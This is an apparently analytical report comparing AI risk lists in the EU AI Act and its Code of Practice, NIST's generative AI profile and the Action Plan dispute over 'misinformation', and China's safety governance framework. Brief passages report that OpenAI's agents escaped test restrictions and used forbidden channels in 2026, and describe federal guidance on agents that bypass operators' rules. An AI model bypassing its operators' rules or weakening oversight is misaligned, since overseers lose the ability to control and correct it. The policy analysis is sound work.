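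The numerical threshold and the definition also diverge over time. The threshold stays fixed while companies train ever larger models, so more models pass it each year. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models assumed that the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. In a July 2025 statement, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update it, give providers a quick way to contest it, and consider measures of capability. The definition, by contrast, refers to whichever models are the most advanced at the time. Hacker and colleagues point out that an older model can therefore lose its status when a better one appears, although people still use it and its risks haven't changed.

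### What providers have to do

Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including through organised attempts to find weaknesses. They must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. An open licence can lift some of the documentation duties, but Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that this relief doesn't extend to models with systemic risk.

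According to the legal text quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), the duty to assess risks covers those from a model's development as well as its sale and use. But in the preamble, which the Future of Life Institute also publishes, legislators defined general-purpose models to exclude those in use before their release. It is therefore debatable how far the rules apply to an unreleased model that breaks out of a test, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026.

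The Act states these duties in a few lines, and the details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Bengio chaired one of the three working groups behind the chapter. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The developer xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show in some other way that they meet them. Signing makes it easier to show compliance, but following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" that a company has obeyed the law.

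### The four specified risks

Signatories must assess four risks for every model with systemic risk, regardless of what other risks they identify. The last column of the table shows how Bengio and colleagues classify each of the four.

| Specified risk | Definition in the Code, shortened | Group in the *International AI Safety Report* |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to obtain or much more damaging | Malicious use |
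| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Malfunctions |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure | Malicious use |
| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the "strategic distortion" of what people do or believe, aimed at large populations or at those who take high-stakes decisions, by persuading, deceiving or individually targeting them | Malicious use |

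The definitions for weapons and cyberattacks depend on the difference a model makes, such as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for an attacker. A model that only repeats what a library already offers would not meet them. The most relevant evidence is therefore an uplift study like the trial by Hong and colleagues, whose inconclusive result shows how hard it could be for a company or regulator to prove that a model makes such a difference.

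The Code's drafters did not set a level at which any of the four risks becomes unacceptable. Each provider writes and justifies its own criteria, including risk tiers, and sends them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Nor did the drafters specify which model abilities lead to which risks, so two companies could follow the Code faithfully and still test for different things. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), which compares existing tests of AI models with the Code, makes its own links between abilities and risks.

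### What the drafts contained and the final text dropped

| First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, open for comment until January 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity risks | Cyber offence | Cyber offence |
| CBRN risks | CBRN risks | CBRN |
| Loss of control | Loss of human oversight | Loss of control |
| Automated AI research | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control |
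| Persuasion and manipulation | Large-scale, harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation |
| Large-scale discrimination | Large-scale, illegal discrimination | No entry |

The first column follows the summary in DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*, and the second comes from the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Discrimination is the only one of the six risks dropped from the list, but it remains among the examples that providers use when looking for further risks.

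The entry on manipulation stayed in the Code but became much narrower. According to Mondaq's *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the first draft's entry covered large-scale disinformation and misinformation and a loss of trust in the media. The second draft gave election interference as an example. The final definition mentions none of these, although the drafters added that manipulative capabilities could undermine democratic processes. The definition refers to strategy, which implies a purpose, so it probably excludes false statements that a model makes by accident and the gradual loss of trust that the UN's scientific panel calls epistemic erosion.

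The second draft also named surveillance and single points of failure as additional risks to consider. Neither term survives among the final text's examples, which do include privacy and, as a newcomer, "concentration of power". (The Act has separate bans on some biometric surveillance.)

Hacker and colleagues describe considerable tension over the list during the negotiations. One side wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers, while the other wanted equal attention to fundamental rights, because harm to those rights is likely to come sooner and to affect many vulnerable people. The wider list meant more uncertainty for providers and costs that were harder to calculate.

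The drafters had explained in the second draft that they looked for risks that major international reports recognised, that could be assessed at the level of the model provider, and that companies or scientists had already begun to assess. The reports they cited included the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, the interim report of the UN's advisory body and the OECD's ten priority risks. Discrimination or bias appears in some form in the work of all three bodies, so lack of recognition doesn't explain why the drafters dropped it. A likelier reason is that the statute requires a risk to be "specific" to the most advanced models, and far older programs discriminate too.

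Hacker and colleagues blame the statute itself. They accept that legislators may want to spare small companies or focus on the most likely sources of harm, but they want the Act to present that as a choice about whom to regulate, without implying that only the most advanced models can cause systemic harm. One of their counterexamples is "nudification", in which people use ordinary image models to make fake sexual images. Their criticism of the law is convincing, but the drafters of the Code had to apply the Act's definition and could not rewrite it.

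### How a provider looks for other risks

A risk outside the four can still count if the provider identifies it. The provider first lists risks under five broad types (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole), using the Code's examples, incident records and anything the AI Office or the EU's scientific panel has communicated. It then checks each risk against the three parts of the legal definition and against signs of danger, such as harm that spreads fast or is irreversible. It also considers possible sources of risk, including the 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 other factors listed in the Code, such as how the company releases the model.

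The provider writes scenarios for each risk that qualifies as systemic, tests the model and estimates the risk. If the risk is unacceptable by the provider's own criteria, the provider must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The provider must complete this process at least once before putting the model on the market, and must keep monitoring the model after release.

Discrimination is easily identified as a possible systemic risk, because non-discrimination is among the examples and "discriminatory bias" is among the tendencies. To qualify, however, it must also be specific to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues reluctantly conclude that current law requires the risk to be significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. If a new model discriminates about as much as an old one, the risk doesn't count as systemic, however many people the model harms.

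Power concentration may also be hard to classify as a systemic risk, because it comes largely from the cost of training rather than from any model's capabilities. The provider would also have to treat its own success as a danger. The Commission's competition officials deal with market power under other laws.

### A model that writes political messages

Suppose a model is good at writing political messages and its training passed 10^25 operations. A party's press officer uses it to draft a leaflet on housing, prints the party's name on it and sends it to every household. The leaflet targets a large population through persuasion, and those words, taken literally, would cover almost any election campaign. The word "distortion" probably keeps the leaflet outside the definition, because readers know who is addressing them and can weigh the argument accordingly.

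A campaign could connect the same model to thousands of fake accounts that chat with voters for days, adapt to each voter and hide who is paying. This would closely fit the definition, which specifically mentions conversations over several turns and influence that people "cannot reasonably detect".

Before either of these things happens, the provider must judge whether the model significantly adds to anyone's ability to run the covert campaign. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that it might, although a model's size mattered less for persuasion than its later tuning. If a risk must be markedly greater in the most advanced models to count under the Act, manipulation qualifies less clearly than cyberattacks do. Signatories have to assess manipulation anyway because it is on the list, but a company that has not signed could argue that it does not qualify.

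If the campaign instead used a small open model, like the one Hackenburg's team tuned to match a larger model, voters might not notice a difference. The model would fall far below the compute threshold, and unless the Commission designated it, nobody would have systemic-risk duties for it. Other parts of the Act would still apply. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to disclose that they are automated. Article 5 bans some manipulative techniques, even when the manipulation is unintentional, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the threshold for this ban as high and partly subjective.

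Google, one of the signatories, already tests for manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), by Google researchers, counted how often a model used manipulative cues and measured its effect on people. Participants used a model explicitly instructed to steer them, a model without such instructions, or no AI. Google DeepMind (2026) has also added an exploratory warning level for manipulation to its safety policy. It covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "in direct human-AI interactions", possibly causing severe harm. A mass of invented letters objecting to a new hospital involves no conversation with the reader, so it would seem to fall outside Google's level but meet the Code's definition if it reached enough people. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the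 signatories' joint taskforce has discussed which manipulation scenarios companies should assess, so their tests may converge.

### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2026) does not classify any of the Code's four specified risks as systemic. It uses that category for risks to the labour market and human autonomy.

The International AI Safety Report and the EU's AI Act use "systemic risk" for largely different things. If a model helps a terrorist make a pathogen, the Act treats that as a systemic risk, because the danger comes from an advanced capability and the harm could be enormous. The report classes it as malicious use. If millions of office workers lose income because their employers adopt ordinary AI tools, the report counts that as systemic, but the Act probably doesn't unless the most advanced models make the loss markedly worse.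 Yoshua Bengio helped write both the report and the EU's Code of Practice, so the difference probably comes more from the statute than from disagreement between scientists.

Regulators first applied the term "systemic risk" to banks. In finance it means the breakdown of a whole system through the connections between its parts, as when one bank's failure brings down others. Hacker and colleagues object that the Act focuses on the capabilities of one model at a time and so misses failures that spread between models, platforms and institutions. A single point of failure would be a textbook systemic risk in finance, but neither the final Code nor the 2026 edition of Bengio's report gives it a separate heading. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues more broadly that the Act turns systemic risk into a flexible legal category without making it any more certain.

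### Elections and the Digital Services Act

The EU has a second law on systemic risk. The Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so the threshold is a matter of reach. Legislators gave no definition of systemic risk there. They listed four groups of risk that the companies must assess and reduce:

- the spread of illegal content
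- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being

Companies must also consider how the design of their recommendation systems contributes to systemic risk, which is an issue in the dispute over what TikTok showed Romanian voters in 2024.

The Digital Services Act is probably the more useful law for the covert campaign with invented accounts. A large platform has to deal with the effect on an election whether a frontier model, a small model or people wrote the messages. Hacker and colleagues prefer the Act's approach, partly because it covers an older platform for as long as the platform is large, and partly because it doesn't require proof of an impact on the market. Other scholars they cite are more critical of its open-ended list of risks, because political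 pressure and bargaining by the platforms could influence how the list is interpreted.

Both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act can apply when a platform builds in an AI model. The AI Act's preamble suggests presuming that such a platform has met its duties for the model if it manages risks under the Digital Services Act, unless significant risks appear that this act does not cover. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into the platform X after manipulated sexual images made with xAI's tool Grok appeared there. It used the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission could not then enforce the AI Act's rules for models, and the four specified risks do not include fake sexual images. From 2 December 2026, an amendment to the AI Act bans systems that generate such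 images without consent.

### Enforcement since 2 August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. It can inspect models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have longer to comply. When it announced the start of enforcement, the Commission named five large-scale risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, the four in the Code plus threats to fundamental rights. Enforcers may therefore interpret the duties as extending beyond the Code's four risks.

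In late August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which are not findings that a company broke the law. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets. One set asked developers, whom the Commission has not named, about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In October, Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about safety and security. If Mondaq's account is right, that figure refers to the requests about training data, and the number of companies answering about systemic risk is unknown and probably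 much smaller.

etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) links the requests to the incidents of the summer, in which OpenAI's agents used websites and channels that the company's rules forbade. A Commission spokesperson said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. In extreme cases the Commission can have a model withdrawn or recalled, and it is building secure test environments so that it need not rely on the companies' own results. The first penalties may be modest. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more orders to correct faults than large fines in the first year, and thinks that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

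Outsiders have only limited ways to start a case. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels at the AI Office. Employees and contractors can report anonymously, which the Code's drafters had asked for in 2025. Companies that build on someone else's model can complain about its provider. The general complaints form is open to everybody but does not cover the duties on general-purpose models, so a voter who believes that a provider ignored the risk of manipulation cannot use it.

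## United States: NIST's twelve risks and the dispute over misinformation

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the main American list of AI risks in 2024 as voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. A year later the White House told NIST to remove several terms, including "misinformation", from the framework to which the list belongs. Coverage of false information had also narrowed while the EU's Code was being drafted, but a statute limited the choices there. The change in Washington came from a new administration with different views about the government's role in policing speech.

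### The framework and its profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which Congress requested in a 2020 law, gives organisations a method for handling AI risk. It has four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (work out where a system will operate and whom it could affect), measure (test the system) and manage (decide what to do about the risks found). Each organisation chooses how much risk to accept, although NIST advises it to stop developing or using a system when severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present. NIST organised the framework more around the qualities of a trustworthy system, such as reliability, security, privacy and fairness, than around harms.

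In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI directed NIST to write a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework covering generative AI, the kind that produces text, images, sound or video. NIST published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* in July 2024. A profile applies the framework's four functions to one setting or technology. This one defines twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and suggests actions against them.

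The last column of the table shows an optional grouping that NIST offers in a footnote. NIST based it partly on the interim edition of Bengio's report, so the groups are close to that report's categories of malfunctions, malicious use and systemic risks.

| | Risk | What it covers | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or design tools for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Misuse |
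| 2 | Confabulation | False content that a model states with confidence | Malfunction |
| 3 | Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, advice to self-harm or break the law | Malfunction |
| 4 | Data privacy | Leaks, unauthorised use or exposure of personal data | All three |
| 5 | Environmental impacts | Damage to ecosystems from heavy computing | Systemic |
| 6 | Harmful bias or homogenization | Amplified bias, worse results for some groups or languages, output that is too uniform | Malfunction |
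| 7 | Human-AI configuration | Relying on a system too much, avoiding it without reason, or becoming emotionally attached to it | Misuse |
| 8 | Information integrity | Easier production and spread of content that blurs fact and fiction, including large disinformation campaigns | Misuse |
| 9 | Information security | Easier cyberattacks, and new ways to attack AI systems themselves | Misuse |
| 10 | Intellectual property | Copying of protected works, exposure of trade secrets | Systemic |
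| 11 | Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent | Misuse |
| 12 | Value chain and component integration | Data, models or software from other suppliers that nobody has vetted or can trace | Malfunction |

Misuse therefore has no heading of its own, although the optional grouping puts six of the twelve risks under it. One of the six fits oddly, because someone who trusts a chatbot too much or grows attached to it is using it unwisely but does not mean to harm anyone.

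Privacy is the only risk that NIST puts in all three groups. Developers may train a model on personal data without consent, and the model may later repeat some of it. A model can also infer sensitive facts absent from its training data by combining scattered pieces of information, and even a wrong guess can harm someone if an employer believes it. The list has no entry for surveillance. NIST wrote for organisations managing their own systems, and a police force that deliberately uses a well-made system to watch people has not failed at risk management.

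### An evidence test, loosely applied

NIST limited the profile to risks with "an existing empirical evidence base" in 2024 and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. That is why the twelve do not include loss of control, which the British discussion paper and Bengio's interim report both covered.

NIST also included weapons, although by its own rule this risk looks like a borderline case at best. It cites research in which language models gave people planning a biological attack only minimal help beyond an ordinary search engine. It describes the danger as one that generative AI may enable "in the future", and concedes that some of the abilities in question lie beyond existing tools. Including the risk was probably sensible, given how bad an attack would be, but the same judgement about severity could have justified including loss of control.

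### What NIST means by information integrity

NIST took its definition of information integrity from a 2022 White House research roadmap, which describes it as the "spectrum of information and associated patterns of its creation, exchange, and consumption in society". This is too broad to test anything against, but the description of high-integrity information that follows is useful. Such information separates fact from fiction, opinion and inference, indicates uncertainty, and shows how thoroughly someone has checked it. A reader can trace it to its source, verify it and tell roughly when it will go out of date.

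Truth is only one of these conditions. If invented residents objected to a new hospital, their objections would not meet all the conditions even if they were accurate, because no reader could trace them to a real person. In that respect, NIST's conditions cover synthetic consensus better than a rule against false statements would.

NIST includes both accidental misinformation, particularly when it stems from confabulation, and deliberate disinformation. In the footnote, NIST nonetheless puts the whole risk under misuse, while noting that some risks cut across the groups. As an example of the damage, it cites a synthetic picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that went viral and briefly pushed down the stock market. NIST also expects false content to erode trust in genuine evidence.

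The suggested actions are mostly practical:

- measure how well an organisation's methods for marking the origin of content work, including watermarks and cryptographic signatures
- check generated information for accuracy, especially when it comes from several sources or an unknown one
- list the possible harms from misinformation, deepfakes and tampered content, rank them by likelihood and impact, and judge how far tracing the origin of content would help with each
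- use tools that verify digital signatures and identify "patterns associated with misinformation or manipulation"

The emphasis on origin arose because NIST's public working group confined itself to governance, the origin of content, testing before release and the disclosure of incidents. This is a limitation, since a watermark can show that a machine made a picture but not whether a caption is true. None of the four actions involves a platform taking anything down. The last comes closest to a judgement about speech, because somebody has to decide what a pattern of misinformation looks like.

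### Dependence without market concentration

NIST does not list market concentration among its twelve risks. It comes closest under the value chain risk, where it notes that developers reuse a limited number of foundation models (large general models on which others build) because these models are hard to train. Under bias and homogenization, it adds that such models can become "bottlenecks", or single points of failure. It also warns of algorithmic monoculture, in which many employers or lenders rely on the same algorithm and all make the same mistake.

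NIST's remedies are steps that a single customer can take, such as listing its suppliers, recording where it depends too heavily on third-party data, preparing a fallback and negotiating contracts that guarantee support. These steps would help a bank survive the failure of its AI supplier. They would do little for a market in which the fallback supplier runs on the same underlying model, a problem no customer can fix alone. Antitrust enforcers have separate powers over the market itself.

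### The instruction of July 2025

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order and support AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing" (The National, *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name*, 2026). President Trump revoked the order after taking office, and on 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends that NIST revise its framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

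Taken literally, this would change little in the 2023 framework, whose body contains neither "misinformation" nor "climate", although NIST does ask organisations to assess the environmental impact of training and running models. The framework does refer explicitly to diversity. One category covers prioritising workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and an appendix lists specialists in those subjects among the people who help design AI systems. Misinformation appears in the 2024 profile, in the definition of information integrity and in the actions. NIST's public notice of the revision mentions only the 2023 framework, so it is unclear whether the profile will change too.

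### The argument from free speech

The administration argues that because people will depend on AI to educate their children, do their jobs and follow the news, developers should build it with free expression in mind, and government policy should not get in the way. It also wants the models the government buys to reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". In an executive order from the same year, it claims that diversity policies distort facts about sex and race, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America’s AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025).

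This argument presumably extends to NIST because a federal agency that calls misinformation a risk encourages developers to suppress whatever officials consider false. The worry is reasonable, since officials do get facts wrong and a company that hopes for federal contracts may treat voluntary advice as an order. The UN's advisory body shared the fear of censorship.

But that argument works better against a rule requiring removal than against this profile, in which most of the advice on information concerns where content came from. Labelling a picture as machine-made leaves everyone free to publish it. The administration has also set a content standard of its own. Arnold & Porter's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's note for companies, points out that language models sold to the federal government will have to show "truth-seeking" and ideological neutrality. Somebody in government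 must decide whether a model is neutral, which is hardly easier than deciding whether a claim is misinformation. A defender of this standard could answer that any buyer may specify what it buys, while NIST advises the whole economy. That distinction is fair, though a contract condition is binding, unlike NIST's advice.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also doubts that there were many obstacles to remove. It notes that the plan counts ideological bias among the obstacles to AI, and replies that the United States has little red tape compared with Europe or even, in some respects, China. Arnold & Porter point out that companies that have relied on the framework may need to supplement it if they still want protection against the risks it stops naming. A chatbot that gives customers false information remains a problem for the firm that runs it, even if NIST no longer lists misinformation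 as a risk.

Business groups have defended the framework on narrower grounds. In February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations asked the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, to keep the framework's core structure. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) quotes their argument that the framework gives everyone a "common language" and works across jurisdictions. The associations accepted that "targeted modifications" were coming, and in the quoted passages they do not ask to keep the word "misinformation", whose removal would not affect the method they valued.

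### What NIST has revised

In August 2026, more than a year after the instruction, NIST's website still carried the 2023 framework with a notice that a revision was in progress. NIST said it would update the framework's playbook of suggested actions only after the revision was finished. It had planned to review the framework by 2028 with formal input from the AI community, and it lists open, consensus-driven updating among the framework's aims, but the Action Plan had already determined some of the changes.

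NIST's new work has been mainly on security. In December 2025 it issued a preliminary draft profile on cybersecurity and AI. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* says the profile covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. In November NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI agents and ways to limit them, with comments open until 18 December. The taxonomy is also a detailed risk classification, but it sorts attacks by features such as the attacker's goals and knowledge and the stage at which they attack.

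The names of NIST's AI bodies have changed faster than its risk framework. The Biden administration's AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Its consortium of outside organisations dropped "safety" from its title at the end of May 2026, when it had about 280 members. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists six task groups for the new version, including one on chemical and biological security and one on the bias and limitations of generative tools, so the consortium still covers bias. FedScoop also reports that the agency has published no records of the consortium's meetings or results, which makes it difficult to tell how much has changed beyond the name.

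A later executive order directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in official communications. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Elsewhere the term usually means a machine far more capable than any person, but American officials now use it for the same systems they previously called artificial intelligence.

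### What federal assessment now covers

The centre focuses on national security risks, above all cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) lists the agency's wider tasks under the Action Plan, including security-related evaluations of models, standards for high-security data centres, and research on whether leading Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers.

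That last task is in effect an assessment of information integrity, because evaluators must judge whether a model gives a distorted account of the world. The research on media control that the UN panel cites suggests this concern has some basis. Deepfakes also remain a policy concern. Paul Hastings, another law firm, notes that the plan describes malicious deepfakes as a growing threat to individuals, institutions and the courts, where forged evidence could obstruct justice. NIST's slides accordingly include a proposal to turn its deepfake evaluation programme into a formal guideline.

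The fake picture of the Pentagon shows a gap between these tasks. The work on deepfakes would apply if a lawyer offered the picture as evidence, and the evaluations of Chinese models might catch a similar falsehood if a foreign government had shaped the model behind it. Neither covers a domestic prankster who makes stocks fall for a few minutes, but the 2024 profile clearly does.

### Agents that break their limits

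Loss of control has moved in the opposite direction. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. They cover agents that, without instruction, bypass their operators' rules or weaken human oversight. ExecutiveGov reports that the steps include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, confirming containment before the agents resume work, and notifying the government.

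Two years earlier this would have fallen under the speculative risks that NIST excluded. By October 2026 OpenAI's agents had escaped their restrictions, and federal guidance now covers a harm that the 2024 list left out. The summer's events can't be the whole explanation, because NIST had already held a workshop on AI incidents in May and the Action Plan had asked for guidance.

The evidence on false information did not weaken in a comparable way. The persuasion experiments of 2025 and 2026 gave more reason for concern than there had been when NIST wrote the profile. One could still argue that NIST had overrated the problem, since Bengio's team had not found such manipulation to be widespread. The administration based its case on free speech, which would apply just as well if AI-generated falsehoods were rampant. The order to drop the word is therefore not evidence of how common the harm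 is.

Information integrity had also come onto the list by a political route, through one president's executive order and a definition from his White House. The difference is that NIST then tied it to published research, which anyone can still check. The reason for an omission matters too, because two lists can leave out environmental damage for quite different reasons. Bengio's team dropped its section on the subject to concentrate on emerging risks, while the White House wanted climate change out of NIST's framework as a matter of policy.

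### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on what it calls super intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. By the AP's account, it deals more with who checks a company's work than with which harms to check for, so an auditor would still need a list of risks from another source. A company that uses the 2024 profile as that list would have its auditor examine information integrity, while one that follows the centre's priorities might have its auditor examine only weapons, cyberattacks and agents that escape their limits.

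## China and India: national frameworks and their categories

Chinese officials kept false information on their list of AI risks, and tied it to national security and social order, while the White House was telling NIST to drop the word "misinformation". India's shorter list also puts disinformation campaigns under national security. Both governments worry about depending on foreign suppliers, which shapes how they treat market concentration.

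### Who wrote the Chinese framework

China has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), formed by the Standardization Administration of China, issued version 1.0 on 9 September 2024 (Xinhua, *China releases security governance framework concerning AI*, 2024). Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. According to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), TC260 issued it with the national computer emergency response centre, under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors. TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, again under the CAC's guidance (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026).

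None of the three versions is binding. Their scope is wide partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. As Sheehan and Singer explain, it can refer to a model escaping control, a hacked server or politically sensitive content.

### From two groups of risk to three

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) has 26 entries, half on risks inherent in the technology and half on risks in its application. Version 2.0 added a third group, derivative risks, for the wider effects of large-scale use on society and the environment. The table lists all the 2024 entries in shortened form. Its last column relies on Sheehan and Singer; *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards; and a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*.

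| Group | Entries in version 1.0 | Later changes on the same subject |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent: models and algorithms | Unexplainable results, bias, poor robustness, theft and tampering, unreliable output, adversarial attacks | More detail in 2.0 |
| Inherent: data | Illegal collection and use, harmful or poisoned training data, careless annotation, leaks | More detail in 2.0 |
| Inherent: systems | Defects and backdoors, insecure computing infrastructure, disrupted supply of chips and software | 3.0 still lists foreign export controls |
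| Application: cyberspace | Harmful content, users misled about what is real, leaks by careless staff, cyberattacks, flaws passed on through reused models | 2.0 adds the dangers of open models |
| Application: real world | Failures in fields such as finance and transport, crime, misuse of dual-use technology for weapons | 2.0 says more about terrorists gaining weapons knowledge |
| Application: cognitive | Information cocoons, cognitive warfare | Both remain in 3.0 |
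| Application: ethical | Discrimination and a wider "intelligence divide", upheaval in the social order, AI beyond human control | 2.0 puts ethical concerns in the derivative group |
| Application: agents and robots | No entry | Separate entries in 3.0 |
| Derivative | No such group | 2.0 adds lost jobs, pressure on energy and resources, and harm to education and innovation |

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says version 1.0 included all three groups, but the 2024 text has only two.

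The framework sorts risks by how far the harm lies from the AI system. This is close to Bengio's approach of sorting by how a harm arises, but it gives different results. Stealing a model's parameters counts as an inherent risk, even though theft is deliberate, because the weakness is in the model. Misuse has no category of its own. Using AI to write malicious code falls under cyberspace risks, using it to build a weapon under real-world risks, and using it to spread propaganda under cognitive risks.

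TC260 matches its risk groups with technical countermeasures, so developers can see which faults to repair and service providers can see which uses to restrict. This works less well for derivative risks, such as harm to the labour market, which developers cannot repair.

In 2024 TC260 sorted risks without ranking them, and DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) contrasts this with the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. Version 2.0 of the framework introduced five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. A modest system that millions of people rely on can therefore receive a higher risk level, whereas the EU's threshold for general-purpose models is based primarily on computing power. Sheehan and Singer find the grading rather general and bureaucratic. Regulators in each sector are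 meant to fill in the details, and ten days after publication TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard.

### Cognitive risk

TC260 uses "cognitive risks" to mean dangers to what people think and what a society comes to believe, and it lists two. One is "information cocoons", in which an AI service learns a person's habits and preferences, then offers more of the same until the person rarely sees anything else. The other is cognitive warfare, which includes fake news, forged recordings, extremist propaganda, interference in other countries' affairs, and social media bots that gain "discourse power and agenda-setting power".

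According to TC260, AI can shape "public values", and anyone who uses it to do so from abroad may disturb a country's social order and endanger its sovereignty. A separate entry on harmful content also links public opinion to the state, listing "ideological security" alongside national security and citizens' lives and property.

The thousand invented residents who object to a new hospital would fit the entry on bots even if all their claims were true, and they would also fail NIST's conditions for information integrity. The two approaches differ when the information is sound. An accurate, well-sourced account of official corruption meets NIST's conditions, but an official who reads "ideological security" broadly could treat it as a threat.

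China's binding rules give some reason to expect the broad reading. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that these rules classify AI systems mainly by their capacity to shape political discourse, and much less by their potential harm to individual rights. Its examples include the 2023 rules on generative AI, which require security assessments and adherence to "core socialist values" from services with "public opinion attributes". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites two studies with similar conclusions. One finds that content safety is the common thread in China's AI rules, and the other that controlling information is the government's top concern.

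These criticisms fit the binding rules better than the framework, where political content takes up only a few of 26 entries. But companies must obey the rules, so the rules are probably the better guide to official priorities. Sheehan and Singer similarly write that controlling politically sensitive content has been the main driver of binding AI regulation, while privacy, discrimination and jobs have played a supporting part.

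Labelling supports a more favourable reading, because labels help readers whatever the government's motives are. TC260 warns that people cannot judge content if they don't know whether a machine made it, and Chinese standards for labelling AI-generated content are now in force. However, the 2023 rules on synthetic content pair labels with real-name verification, which makes it easier for the authorities to find whoever posted something.

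According to OhmyNews, Americans fear technology escaping human beings, while China fears it escaping the order of state and society. This describes the 2026 debate fairly well, but it leaves out NIST's 2024 profile, which had a full entry on disinformation.

### Weapons, cyberattacks and open models

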